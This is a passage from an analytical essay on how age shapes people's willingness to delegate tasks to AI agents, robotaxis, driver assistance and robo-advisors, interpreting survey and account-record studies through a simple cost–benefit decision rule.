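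Some people enjoy the task, which lowers cS and can make it negative. Someone who enjoys spending a week planning a holiday loses that pleasure if an agent does it in a minute. Retired people have more time for both enjoyable and tedious tasks, so the direction of this effect probably varies by task.

The stakes also change with age. A 35-year-old who loses $10,000 through an agent's mistake and plans to retire at 65 can make it up by saving about $330 more a year. A 62-year-old with the same plan would need to save more than $3,300 more a year, and a retired person may have no earnings to save from. Parents may set L higher for anything that affects their children. Wealth makes a given loss easier to absorb, but it also means that an agent managing the money can lose more of it.

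Older people dislike risk more on average, but under the rule this does not imply that they should delegate less. L multiplies the difference between qA and qS, so higher stakes strengthen the case for whichever party the person trusts more. As her savings grow, a cautious 75-year-old has more reason to delegate if she thinks an automated portfolio is safer than her own stock-picking, and more reason to keep control if she thinks the opposite.

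### The wish to avoid decisions

People may also delegate because they dislike deciding. The rule can include this as a further benefit, v, the value of being spared the choice:

(qA − qS)·L + cS + v − cM − k > 0.

If v is $30, the net value of delegating for the traveller with a $50 learning cost rises from −$24 to +$6, so she delegates even though she trusts the agent no more than before. Psychologists have often assumed that older people are more eager to avoid decisions, which would make v increase with age.

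A meta-analysis of questionnaire studies found the reverse, with older people reporting slightly less avoidance of decisions. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the association between age and … avoidant decision-making style* (Leon, Weidemann and Bailey, 2025) combined 19 studies with 7,969 participants and found a correlation of −0.09 between age and avoidance (95% confidence interval −0.15 to −0.04). The correlation was −0.12 for complete avoidance, which covers postponing decisions and leaving them to others. It was −0.06, and not statistically significant, for partial avoidance, a tendency to lean on other people's advice and support.

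A correlation of −0.09 means that age accounts for less than 1% of the variation in avoidance, so the result is stronger evidence against a large increase with age than for a real decline. The studies compared people of different ages at a single point in time. Leon and colleagues suggest that the correlation may reflect ageing rather than birth cohort, because it did not depend on a study's year of publication. This inference has the same weakness as the one drawn from Hauk's stable age gap.

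Experiments that offer people actual choices suggest the opposite. In *To Choose or Not to Choose* (Nolte and Löckenhoff, 2023), 432 adults faced four consumer and health decisions, each of which they could make or avoid. Older participants avoided them more often. Neither cognitive ability nor emotion explained the difference, and older people did not find the decisions harder. In *Age Differences in Open-Ended Decision Evaluations and Their Implications for Decision Avoidance* (Nolte and Löckenhoff, 2024), avoidance again rose with age among 227 people aged 18 to 88. A third study, *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, found no effect of age on how much people used advice.

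The questionnaires cover general habits, while the experiments present unfamiliar choices. Someone who has used the same bank and travel agent for 30 years may seldom put off a decision, and so report little avoidance, but still decline to choose between four new health plans. Leon and colleagues warn that behavioural tasks might give different results. The experiments seem more relevant to predicting how people will respond to a new kind of agent.

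People who avoid decisions may not want to delegate them to an agent. Choosing an agent is an unfamiliar decision, and an agent that asks for approval returns some choices to its user. Someone who avoids decisions might never sign up for an agent, yet leave everything to one that was switched on by default on a new phone.

### What 289 people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, measured several of these influences together. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine of the survey's 45 tasks, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from none (0) to all (4).

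Average scores ranged from 1.51 for mental health and emotional support to 2.40 for travel. People chose "the entire amount" in 15% of the ratings and "none" in 16%. Many who would hand over most of a task still wanted to approve the important steps. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any.

The table shows the main results of a model that estimated all the influences together. Each figure is the change in the 0–4 score associated with a one-point increase on a five-point scale or, for prior use, with having used AI for that task before.

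| Influence | Change in amount delegated | Closest term in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent to do the task | +0.47 | qA |
| Wanting the AI to lead in a joint effort | +0.20 | None |
| Having used AI for the same task | +0.16 | k and qA |
| Expecting to save money | +0.07 | A cost saving, like cS |
| Worry that life would be less fulfilling | −0.08 | cS, reduced by enjoyment |

Trust has the largest coefficient, but respondents answered the trust question after saying how much they would delegate, and some may have adjusted their answer to match. Wanting the AI to lead is so similar to wanting it to do the task that it explains little. Concern about privacy made no difference once the model controlled for the other influences.

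Nor did two measures of stakes: how much the task affected people's own long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. A possible reason follows from the rule. If higher stakes make people who trust the agent delegate more and people who trust themselves delegate less, the two responses can cancel out in an average. A model would detect them only if it let the effect of stakes vary with trust.

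Wheeler and colleagues included age group as a control but report no coefficient for it in the text, tables or appendix. Even a reported coefficient would have been little use for studying old age, because about 77% of participants were under 45 and at most 28 were 55 or over. All participants had used AI before, so the survey also left out older people who had never used it, the ones who differ most from the young.

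Even a published coefficient of zero would not have shown that age makes no difference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people over 65 trust agents half a point less than younger adults and are 40 percentage points less likely to have used AI for a given task. Using the coefficients in the table, these two differences would lower the amount they want to delegate by

0.5 × 0.47 + 0.4 × 0.16 ≈ 0.30 points.

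That is about the difference between the average scores for travel and for household management. But the model compares older and younger people with the same trust and the same prior use, so none of the 0.30 would appear in the coefficient for age. The model also holds constant people's knowledge of AI, their general attitude to it and how often they use chatbots, and age could affect willingness to delegate through these too.

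Forecasting how many 70-year-olds will delegate requires the total difference between age groups, without controls for trust and prior use. Those controls help answer other questions, such as whether a gap would remain if older people had the same experience with AI as younger people, but the answer can still mislead. A 75-year-old who trusts agents as much as a typical 25-year-old is unusual for their age, and may be a retired engineer with other reasons to delegate. Comparing the two would then mix the effect of age with the effect of having been an engineer.

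### Age beside country and gender

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed a 2023 online survey of 30,994 adults in 35 countries. On average across the countries, 76% agreed at least somewhat that they would use an AI companion for support in day-to-day tasks, 61% would talk to an AI about a minor mental health problem, 50% would let an AI teach their child and 45% would let an AI doctor diagnose them.

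Women were less willing than men in all four cases. These estimates are for men and women with average levels of trust in online information, optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety and loneliness.

| Role | Men | Women | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 89.0% | 84.7% | 4.3 | 0.37 |
| Mental health adviser | 71.3% | 63.6% | 7.7 | 0.36 |
| Teacher | 56.7% | 43.0% | 13.7 | 0.54 |
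| Doctor | 49.3% | 34.8% | 14.5 | 0.60 |

The gap for doctors is more than three times the gap for companions in percentage points, but only about 1.6 times as large in log-odds. Men were about 14 points more willing than women to accept an AI doctor, both among people with low trust in online information and among people with high trust.

Country mattered more than gender. After adjustment for the same personal characteristics, the most and least willing countries were nearly 30 percentage points apart, with Egypt among the most willing and France among the least. These characteristics accounted for about 28% of the variation between countries. The analysis included no national measures, such as income or trust in institutions, that might explain the rest.

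Yankouskaya and colleagues do not report results for age. They used age to make each national sample resemble the country's population but left it out of their models. The survey therefore cannot show whether age matters more or less than gender or country, and the national differences may partly reflect age. If adults in one country were on average 12 years younger than those in another, and willingness fell by half a percentage point with each year of age, the age difference would account for 6 of the nearly 30 points.

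## Driverless cars and driver assistance

Researchers can use driverless taxis, or robotaxis, to directly compare what people of different ages say they would delegate with what they have delegated. Gizmodo reports that one operator, Waymo, offers rides in 11 US cities, which is enough for national surveys to find people who have taken one. Driver assistance is available in far more cars but is harder to study as delegation because the driver still has to watch the road.

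### Willingness and use

In January 2025 the US motoring organisation AAA asked drivers whether they would ride in a robotaxi. According to KQAK, 27% of Millennials, 23% of Gen X and 13% of Baby Boomers said they would. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports a sample of 888 adults and a margin of error of 4.4 points. Millennials were about twice as likely as Boomers to say yes, but if each generation made up about a quarter of the sample, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.6.

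Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025) used a different question, asking 1,542 adults how likely they would be to try a self-driving taxi if one were available to them. The share answering "not likely at all" was 13% among those aged 18 to 29, 17% at 30 to 44, 36% at 45 to 59 and 51% at 60 and over. Thus 87% of the youngest group and 49% of the oldest did not rule it out, again a ratio of nearly two to one.

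Actual use differs much more by age. In the Transportation Heartbeat of America, a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, about 7% had ridden in a self-driving car (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*). The share was 12.8% among those aged 25 to 44 but only 1.1% among those aged 65 and over.

| | Younger group | Older group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would ride in a robotaxi (Millennials, Boomers) | 27% | 13% | 2.1 |
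| Have ridden in a self-driving car (25–44, 65+) | 12.8% | 1.1% | 11.6 |
| Riders per 100 willing people | 47 | 8 | 5.6 |

The ratio of the younger group to the older group was higher for use than for willingness. Among willing people, those in the younger group were more than five times as likely to have ridden as those in the older group. This figure is approximate because the surveys were about a year apart and the Boomers in one, aged roughly 60 to 79, do not quite match the group aged 65 and over in the other.

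In percentage points, the age gap is similar for willingness (14 points) and use (just under 12), so the contrast appears only in the ratios. Ratios are more useful here because the question is why so few of the willing older people went on to ride.

Use also peaks at a later age than willingness. Adults under 30 were the least reluctant in the Marist poll, but people aged 25 to 44 had the highest riding rate in the Transportation Heartbeat survey. People in their early twenties may be willing to ride but have less money for taxis.

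Even the overall level of use is uncertain. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*), while Gallup's figure for October 2025 was 10% (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). In Los Angeles County, which has robotaxis, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless ride-hailing service (MyNewsLA, 2026, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*).

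Riding is unlikely to be more common across the country than in one of the few places with a regular service. The national figures are higher partly because the surveys asked about any ride, which could include a demonstration shuttle or a taxi on a trip to Phoenix. Some respondents may also have counted a ride in a car with driver assistance. The younger group's figure of 47 riders per 100 willing people looks too high for a service in a handful of cities, which also suggests that some made this mistake. If young adults make it more often than older ones, the surveys exaggerate the age gap in use.

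### Why use differs more than willingness

Someone who has taken a robotaxi was usually willing to ride, was in a city with the service, had a reason to take a taxi and could afford the fare. If each of these conditions is less common among older people, the differences multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that willing younger people are four times as likely as willing older people to use ride-hailing apps, and 1.4 times as likely to live in or visit a city with robotaxis. Together, these differences would produce the ratio of 5.6 in the table (4 × 1.4).

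Education and income are strongly associated with riding in driverless cars, but they cannot explain the age gap by themselves. In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in one, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. If every adult aged 25 to 44 had a graduate degree and everyone over 65 had only some college, the younger group would be 5.8 times as likely to have ridden, which is half the actual ratio. More realistically, if a third of the younger group and a fifth of the older group had graduate degrees, the ratio would be only 1.3.

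Income explains even less of the age difference. The riding rate was 12.6% in the highest-income households and 3.4% in the lowest, so even if one age group were entirely in the highest bracket and the other entirely in the lowest, income would produce a ratio of 3.7. People with higher incomes also tend to have more education, so multiplying the income and education ratios would count part of the same effect twice.

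Where people live affects both their willingness to ride in robotaxis and their opportunity to do so. Riding was most common in the West, where most services operate. In the Marist poll, 31% of people in big cities said they were very likely to try a robotaxi, compared with 3% in small towns and 9% in rural areas. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* also reports more acceptance in cities where Waymo operates.

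The age gap in attitudes may be smaller in cities with robotaxis. Mass Transit describes only a slight generation gap in a San Francisco poll, with both younger and middle-aged people more open to driverless cars. Familiarity could explain this, but San Francisco also attracts people who like new technology, and its older residents may already have differed from other older Americans before robotaxis arrived.

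Ride-hailing habits seem the most likely explanation for much of the remaining gap, because people who never order a taxi have no occasion to choose a driverless one, whatever they think of the technology. Mason, Carney and Gaspar (2022), in *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, questioned 85 people aged 65 and over in and around Iowa City. All but one had an active driving licence, and 94% did not use ride-hailing. They said they avoided alternatives to driving mainly because the services were hard to get to or unavailable.

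These Iowans are not typical of older Americans, and the study had no younger group for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the national gap comes from ride-hailing. Still, Batur and Pendyala suggest the same explanation for why 10.2% of men had ridden but only 4.1% of women. In the decision rule, someone who has a car and no taxi app has a low cost of doing the task alone (cS) and a high cost of learning the alternative (k). Older people could therefore use robotaxis considerably more without any change in their trust, for instance if a company served their suburb and let relatives book for them.

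### How much riding changes attitudes

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea. In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, 72% of them would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. Pew's figures are 40% and 5%, but they count only people who would be "extremely or very comfortable". Batur and Pendyala call experience the strongest predictor of comfort. Experience doesn't necessarily cause that comfort, though, since people who fear driverless cars rarely choose to ride in them.

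Selection could account for the entire difference in comfort between people who have ridden in a driverless car and those who haven't. If 7% of adults have ridden in one and 72% of those are comfortable, comfortable riders make up about 5% of all adults. About 25% of all adults are comfortable, so roughly one in five comfortable adults has ridden, compared with one in 38 adults who aren't comfortable. If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as others to take a ride, which is plausible. The same calculation with Pew's figures gives a ratio of about nine.

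At the other extreme, if the riders had started out no more comfortable than everyone else, riding would have raised their comfort by about 51 points. That would still have added less than four points to the national average, because so few people have ridden. Neither survey provides much evidence about older riders. If a fifth of the Transportation Heartbeat respondents were 65 or over, only about 19 of them had been in a self-driving car.

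About three in four adults wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and those who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want this. Whatever the reason for riders' greater trust, it does not seem to come with a willingness to give up final control.

Surveying the same people before and after a ride removes much of the selection problem. Mason and colleagues took their 85 participants on a 90-minute trip in an automated shuttle, over highways, town streets and gravel roads. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and the automation drove between 58% and 93% of the route, depending on the phase of the project. On five-point scales, median trust rose from 3 to 4 and median suspicion fell from 3 to 2.

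Greater trust did not make these participants more willing to ride. Their median rating of openness to the idea fell from 5 to 4, and the change in intention to use such vehicles was not significant after Mason and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The median could not have risen because it started at the maximum of 5, as one would expect among people who volunteered to ride in an automated shuttle. The study also had no comparison group, so any more favourable answers may be partly due to the pleasant afternoon participants had just spent with the researchers.

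People who rode in the later phases, when the automation did more of the driving, felt safer. But the change from before to after the ride did not differ significantly between phases, so these groups may have been more confident from the start. Most participants also underestimated how much the shuttle had driven itself. In the last phase, the average estimate was 76%, and the true figure was 93%.

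Classen, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Autonomous Shuttle Acceptance in Older Drivers*, looked for differences in acceptance among 104 drivers with an average age of 74. Each had ridden for about ten minutes in a shuttle going around 15 miles per hour through a deserted bus depot. Neither age nor a test of mental flexibility predicted their acceptance of automated vehicles. Difficulty with driving predicted intention to use them, but the statistical model explained only about 6% of the variation in intention.

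A fuller model explained 47% of the variance in intention to use, with perceived barriers as the strongest predictor. However, one item on the barriers scale, "I would rarely use an automated vehicle", nearly restates that intention, which makes the result less informative. The lack of an age effect applies only to drivers aged 65 and over. The study did not include young adults, or people who don't drive and might need a shuttle most.

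Offering rides at random would separate the effect of riding from differences between people who choose to ride and people who don't. Suppose researchers offer free robotaxi rides to 500 older people chosen at random from a group of 1,000, and 30% of those 500 accept while nobody else rides. If 27% of the people offered rides later feel comfortable, whether or not they rode, compared with 21% of the others, the offer raised comfort by 6 percentage points. Only 30% of the people offered rides took one, so if an unused offer changes nobody's mind, riding raised comfort among those who rode by 6 ÷ 0.3, or 20 points. Even with 1,000 participants, the margin of error on that estimate would be about 18 points either way, so a useful study of this kind would have to be large.

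### How quickly attitudes move

AAA has asked Americans about self-driving cars every year since 2016, a longer record than the robotaxi surveys provide. The table shows the share of drivers who were afraid to ride in one. The figures for early 2017 come from WYRZ, those for late 2017 from Fortune (2018) and Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), and those for spring 2018 from AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018).

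| | Millennials | Baby Boomers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 73% | 85% | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 49% | 68% | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 64% | – | 73% |

In AAA's surveys, fear of self-driving cars fell during 2017 by 24 percentage points among Millennials and 17 among Baby Boomers, although Fortune described the Boomers as having made the most progress. Within weeks of a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in March 2018, fear among Millennials had risen by 15 points, the largest rise of any generation surveyed. If each round included about 250 Millennials, sampling error could explain a change of around 9 points, but not one of 15 or 24.

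A swing within a few months must be a period effect, but this one differed by generation. Fear rose by less than 15 points among Boomers, so the gap between them and Millennials, which was 19 points in late 2017, shrank. The usual methods for separating age, cohort and period effects assume that an event shifts all ages by the same amount. When it doesn't, the age gap depends on whether a survey takes place before or after the event.

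Young people may have reacted more strongly because they held their opinions less firmly, which would also explain why Millennials moved further in both directions. But AAA did not measure how firmly people held their views, and Millennials may also have seen more coverage of the crash.

Later rounds suggest that the fear lasted. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that 60% of Millennials and 77% of Boomers were afraid in a round that seems to date from 2023. According to AAA, about six in ten Americans were afraid in 2025, and 13% would trust a self-driving vehicle. The share who would trust one was up from 9% a year earlier but still below the 15% that Kelley Blue Book gives for 2022.

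The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by AAA, published a separate series in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). Each yearly sample included about 2,000 drivers who said they understood at least something about vehicle automation. Between 2019 and 2025, trust in self-driving cars and comfort with driverless taxis declined, while trust in driver assistance grew.

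The Foundation also identified 316 drivers who had answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Each time, they chose the level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. Over about five years, the share choosing level 4 or 5, in which the car needs no driver at least some of the time, fell from 34% to 25%. The share choosing level 2, in which the car steers and controls its speed under the driver's supervision, rose from 24% to 32%.

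Here 54 people left the top two levels and only 27 joined them, too large a difference to attribute to chance. Some switching is inevitable because people answer carelessly and anyone who starts at level 5 can only move down, but random switching would leave the totals roughly unchanged. The decline reflects the combined effect of calendar time and ageing. It may not hold for all drivers, because these 316 were not a representative sample and the full yearly samples showed no significant decline in preference for the top levels.

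Public opinion can worsen while use and interest grow. In the Gallup poll, the share expecting driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% in 2018 to 31% in 2025, but the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%. The share who thought roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18% to 13%. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* similarly reports that in 2026 people's impression of Waymo declined while more of them considered using it.

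### Who wants driver assistance

Older drivers tend to prefer driver assistance to a car that drives itself. In the AAA Foundation's surveys, drivers aged 60 and over leaned towards level 2, while younger drivers favoured levels 4 and 5. In *Attitudes Toward Four Levels of Self-Driving Technology Among Elderly Drivers* (Lajunen and Sullman, 2021), 236 drivers aged 65 and over rated level 2 highest and level 5 lowest on all seven qualities in the questionnaire, including safety, comfort and ease of use.

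The AAA Foundation showed respondents a video about the levels of automation and excluded those who still said they understood little. This makes the answers more meaningful, but it may have excluded more older people than younger ones. Findings in the wider literature are less consistent. *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles* reviews some studies that found older people more hostile to automated vehicles, others that found no age difference, and a few that found older people more willing to use them. It also cites evidence that older adults were more accepting of driver assistance, probably because they had more difficulty driving.

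Older drivers' preferences can conflict with their needs. The safety of a level 2 system depends on both the car and the driver supervising it. A driver with failing eyesight may miss the system's mistakes, so it offers them limited protection, and they would gain more from a car that needs no supervision. The older people most attracted to level 2 may be those who drive well and want to stay in charge.

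In earlier AAA rounds, Millennials were more likely than Gen X or Boomers to want automated features in their next car (Fortune, 2017). This seems to contradict older drivers' preference for assistance, but the questions differed. A young driver can want lane keeping in the next car and still prefer a fully driverless one when offered all six levels, and an older driver can rank level 2 first without planning to pay for it.

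In AAA's 2016 survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, 84% of people who did not want such features said they trusted their own driving more than the technology, which fits the classic comparison of trust with self-confidence. Younger generations objected more often to paying extra, which was a reason for 63% of Millennials and 62% of Gen X but 49% of Boomers. That objection matters less now because most newer vehicles include both lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, so many drivers get driver assistance without having chosen it.

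### Use, inattention and taking back control

The number of people who have driver assistance in their cars doesn't show how many use it, or use it properly. In the Iowa study, 38% of the older participants had a car with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, but that figure doesn't measure how often they switched it on or how closely they watched the road. The AAA Foundation cites studies in which drivers frequently disengaged level 2 systems or stopped using them (disuse), and another in which some drivers did other things while the system was running (misuse).

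Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot or Pilot Assist to drive the car without supervision. According to Telematics Wire, Millennials were less afraid of self-driving cars than Boomers but more likely to believe, wrongly, that they could buy a car that would drive while they slept. A driver who believes this has little reason to keep watching the road, so the generation more open to automation may also be more likely to misuse it. This is an inference from people's beliefs rather than from observations of their driving.

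Age differences may also vary with gender. In a study of simulated rides, *Shifting Perceptions and Emotional Responses to Autonomous Vehicles Using Simulated Experiences*, people in general felt moderate discomfort, but young men were more comfortable and less inclined to take control. Comparing young and old drivers without considering gender could therefore attribute to all young drivers what is true mainly of young men. Most research on older people's distrust of self-driving cars relies on surveys, so *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* examined specific factors such as reliability and driving risk.

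With driver assistance, the danger depends on how often drivers look away and how long they need to take back control. Older drivers may look away less often but need longer to take back control. In an invented example, an older driver looks away 10% of the time and then needs 5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and act. A younger driver looks away 30% of the time but needs only 3.5 seconds. The example assumes that both react in time whenever they are watching. At 65 miles per hour, the car travels about 140 feet in the extra 1.5 seconds the older driver needs.

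If a younger driver looks away from the road 30% of the time and an older driver 10%, a hazard that leaves 3 seconds to react catches them at those rates, because neither can respond in time after looking away. If the hazard leaves 4 seconds, the younger driver always recovers, but the older one still fails 10% of the time. When every hazard leaves either 3 or 4 seconds, the younger driver is at greater risk overall if more than a third leave 3 seconds, and the older driver is if fewer do. In either case, the younger driver would look safer in an experiment that measures only how fast people take over after a warning.

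Researchers can use questionnaires to ask drivers whether they look away, but not to time their reactions. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety is running a new survey of what drivers know about driver assistance and how they use it, scheduled to finish in mid-2027 (*Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation*, 2026). To estimate risk by age, researchers would need to combine answers like these with recordings of where drivers look and how they respond when the system fails.

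## Robo-advisors

Investment firms keep records of every account, so studies of robo-advisors can show what people of different ages did with their money. But each set of records covers a single firm's customers, who may be much older or richer than the public.

### What investors hand over

A robo-advisor can take over the jobs of working out how much risk suits a customer, choosing funds to match, and rebalancing, which means trading to restore the chosen mix after markets move. For example, if a $100,000 portfolio is 60% shares and 40% bonds, and shares rise by 25% while bonds stay flat, the portfolio grows to $115,000, with $75,000, or 65%, in shares. Selling $6,000 of shares and buying bonds restores the original mix. Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, cite a large body of research in which investors neglect rebalancing, especially in long-term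 savings plans.

Many services trade on their own once the investor has accepted a plan, while others wait for the investor to act. The French service that Bianchi and Brière studied sets up the first portfolio when the investor accepts it. If the portfolio later drifts too far from the target, the service emails the investor, who decides whether to rebalance. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) describes an earlier tool that recommended changes to a share portfolio when the investor opened it, but the investor had to place every trade.

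A hybrid service adds a human adviser but may still trade automatically. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a hybrid service to model three obstacles to adoption: discomfort with using an algorithm, pessimism about its ability and uncertainty about its performance. In the model, contact with a person can reduce all three. Pessimism corresponds to a low qA in the decision rule, while discomfort is a separate deterrent that remains even when the customer expects the algorithm to do well. If discomfort increases with age, a phone call from an adviser could persuade more older investors to adopt the service than a better algorithm would.

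### A hybrid service with older customers

Rossi and Utkus studied Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, which managed $115 billion in 2019, more than all other robo-advisors combined. Utkus worked for Vanguard until 2020. Their main sample consists of 55,202 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard, joined the service between 2015 and 2017, and stayed for at least six months. Before joining, each customer received a financial plan and discussed it with a human adviser. Once the customer accepted the plan, the service made the trades itself and checked the portfolio every quarter, for a yearly fee of at most 0.30% of the money it managed.

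The customers' average age was 64 and their median age was 65. Only about a tenth were under 46. The median portfolio was worth about $408,000. The average age was 51 in two other studies of brokerage customers that Rossi and Utkus cite.

These ages depend heavily on how old Vanguard's clients already were, so they may not contradict the surveys in which older people are more reluctant to delegate. If 80% of a firm's clients are over 55, and 5% of the older clients and 10% of the younger ones join a robo-advisor, two-thirds of those who join are over 55, even though the younger clients were twice as likely to join.

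Of 319,147 clients who showed some interest in the service, 31% joined. The ages of those who declined would help show whether age affects the decision, but Rossi and Utkus did not include age when they modelled it for about 203,000 people. Clients with more expensive funds were more likely to join, and wealthier clients were less likely, by 3.7 percentage points for each standard deviation of wealth. An appointment scheduled by a human adviser was associated with an increase of about 8 percentage points, though advisers may have contacted the most promising clients first. All the characteristics together explained only about 4% of the variation, so age could still matter.

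Fewer than 5% of customers left each year. After four years, almost 90% of those with $1 million to $5 million in the service were still there, compared with 83% of those with $500,000 to $1 million and 76% of those with less. The wealthier groups also got more human contact, since customers with under $500,000 had no dedicated adviser. When Rossi and Utkus controlled for the level of service, wealthier customers were 20% more likely to leave for each standard deviation of wealth. Human contact may therefore explain why wealthier customers stayed longer. But wealth determines the level of service, so Rossi and Utkus could separate the two effects only by assuming that wealth itself has a smooth effect.

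The model of who left does not include age either. If older customers had larger accounts, they would probably have stayed longer on average even if age itself made no difference. Experience could have the same effect, because people who had been Vanguard clients for longer were five points less likely to have left after four years, and older people can have been clients for longer.

### Who gained at Vanguard

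After joining the robo-advisor, customers held 81% of their fund investments in index funds, up from 46%, and cut their cash from 19% of the portfolio to 2%. Their average Sharpe ratio, the expected return above that of a risk-free investment divided by the portfolio's volatility, rose from 0.329 to 0.382. Expected returns fell slightly, so the gain came from lower volatility.

Rossi and Utkus used a machine-learning model with 14 characteristics to find out who gained most from robo-advice. The share of the portfolio already in equities (company shares) accounted for 78.1% of the model's predictive power, and age for 0.4%. People with almost no equities gained most.

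An earlier version of the study, Rossi and Utkus (2020), *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, gave age a weight of 16.5% and found the largest gains among people between their forties and mid-fifties and among the very old. It measured gains from nine months of actual returns, which depend largely on luck, and its model explained only about 2% of the variation among investors it had not been fitted to. The later model used expected returns and explained about 67%, so its finding of almost no age effect is more credible.

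Even with a weight of 0.4%, 45-year-olds and 75-year-olds may have gained different amounts on average, because holdings of equities and cash may themselves vary with age. In the 2020 version, other things being equal, the service raised the equity share by almost 15 percentage points for customers under 40 and cut it by about 12 points for those over 60.

Customers also saved about six hours a year, which Rossi and Utkus valued at $431 by assuming they were still employed and earned $72 an hour. But half the customers were 65 or older. At $15 an hour, the figure used earlier for a retired traveller, the time is worth $90.

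The advisory fee on a $408,000 portfolio is about $1,220 a year, and cheaper funds save about $530. The remaining $690 is more than the value of the time saved at either wage. A retired customer therefore needs a larger benefit from something else, such as lower risk, help with planning or peace of mind, to make the service worthwhile.

### A service that proposes

Bianchi and Brière studied a robo-advisor that a large French asset manager introduced into employee savings plans in August 2017. Brière works for Amundi, whose savings accounts supplied the data. Employees in these plans receive money each year as part of their pay and divide it among funds their employer offers. Subscribers to the robo-advisor pay a fee that depends on the size of their account.

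By November 2018, about 647,000 employees had access to the service. About 190,000 (29%) had started signing up, but only about 14,600 had subscribed. That is 2.3% of those with access and 8% of those who started.

*Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) compared subscribers with people who started the process but did not subscribe. Account holders were 48 years old on average, and about 90% of the account records came from people between 30 and 65. The sample therefore includes few people of retirement age, whereas half of the Vanguard customers were 65 or over.

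Age made very little difference in the French sample, where 41% of 36-year-olds and 39% of 54-year-olds subscribed. These rates are far above the true ones because the sample included all the subscribers but only 20,000 of the 175,342 people who had dropped out. Correcting for this gives about 7.3% at age 36 and 6.8% at age 54, which is still a small difference.

The direction of the age effect depends on which other variables the model includes. With age alone, each extra year lowered the chance of subscribing by about 0.1 percentage points in the sample. After Bianchi and Brière added gender and account size, each extra year raised it by about 0.1 percentage points. This is probably because older employees had larger accounts, and people with larger accounts were less likely to subscribe. The subscription rate was 45% for people with €845 and 35% for those with €16,800.

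An earlier analysis, *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (Brière and Bianchi, 2022), also found that older people were more likely to subscribe after seeing the proposed portfolio, controlling for other characteristics. So among employees with accounts of the same size, older ones were if anything slightly more willing to use the robo-advisor. The unadjusted age difference is still the one to use for forecasting sign-ups.

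### Who followed the advice, and who gained

No subscriber had cancelled by November 2018, but the service was only 15 months old and subscribers who disliked its advice could ignore the emails, so the lack of cancellations is weak evidence of satisfaction at any age.

A better test is whether people acted on the email alerts. Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with people who had dropped out before subscribing, after working out when the dropouts would have received alerts. An alert brought subscribers' equity shares 4.6 percentage points closer to the target, when the average gap was 6.2 points. Subscribers followed the recommendations less when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020.

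Leaving the decision to subscribers cost them an average of about 0.025% a year compared with automatic rebalancing, or roughly €9 on the average account of €34,811. Demographic characteristics explained little of the variation in losses among investors. An older person who wants to approve each trade would therefore lose little by choosing such a service, provided the reminders arrive and the person acts on most of them.

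Younger subscribers gained more. The table compares the changes at the two ages after people subscribed, in percentage points.

| | Age 36 | Age 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio in equities | +7.9 | +0.7 |
| Annual return after fees | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Part of the extra return due to rebalancing | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Part due to the new portfolio at sign-up | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The robo-advisor recommended fewer equities to older people because they had shorter investment horizons and less tolerance for risk. So some of the younger group's extra return came from taking more risk while share prices were generally rising, and it could have been a loss in a worse period.

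The last two rows follow from Bianchi and Brière's estimate that rebalancing produced 58% of the gain at age 36 and 32% at age 54. By that estimate, the age difference in gains came entirely from rebalancing. This is surprising because the younger group moved far more money into equities at sign-up and should have gained more from the new portfolio as well. The split may be inaccurate because it relies on a comparison with only 1,295 people, who had dropped out but already held roughly the recommended share of equities.

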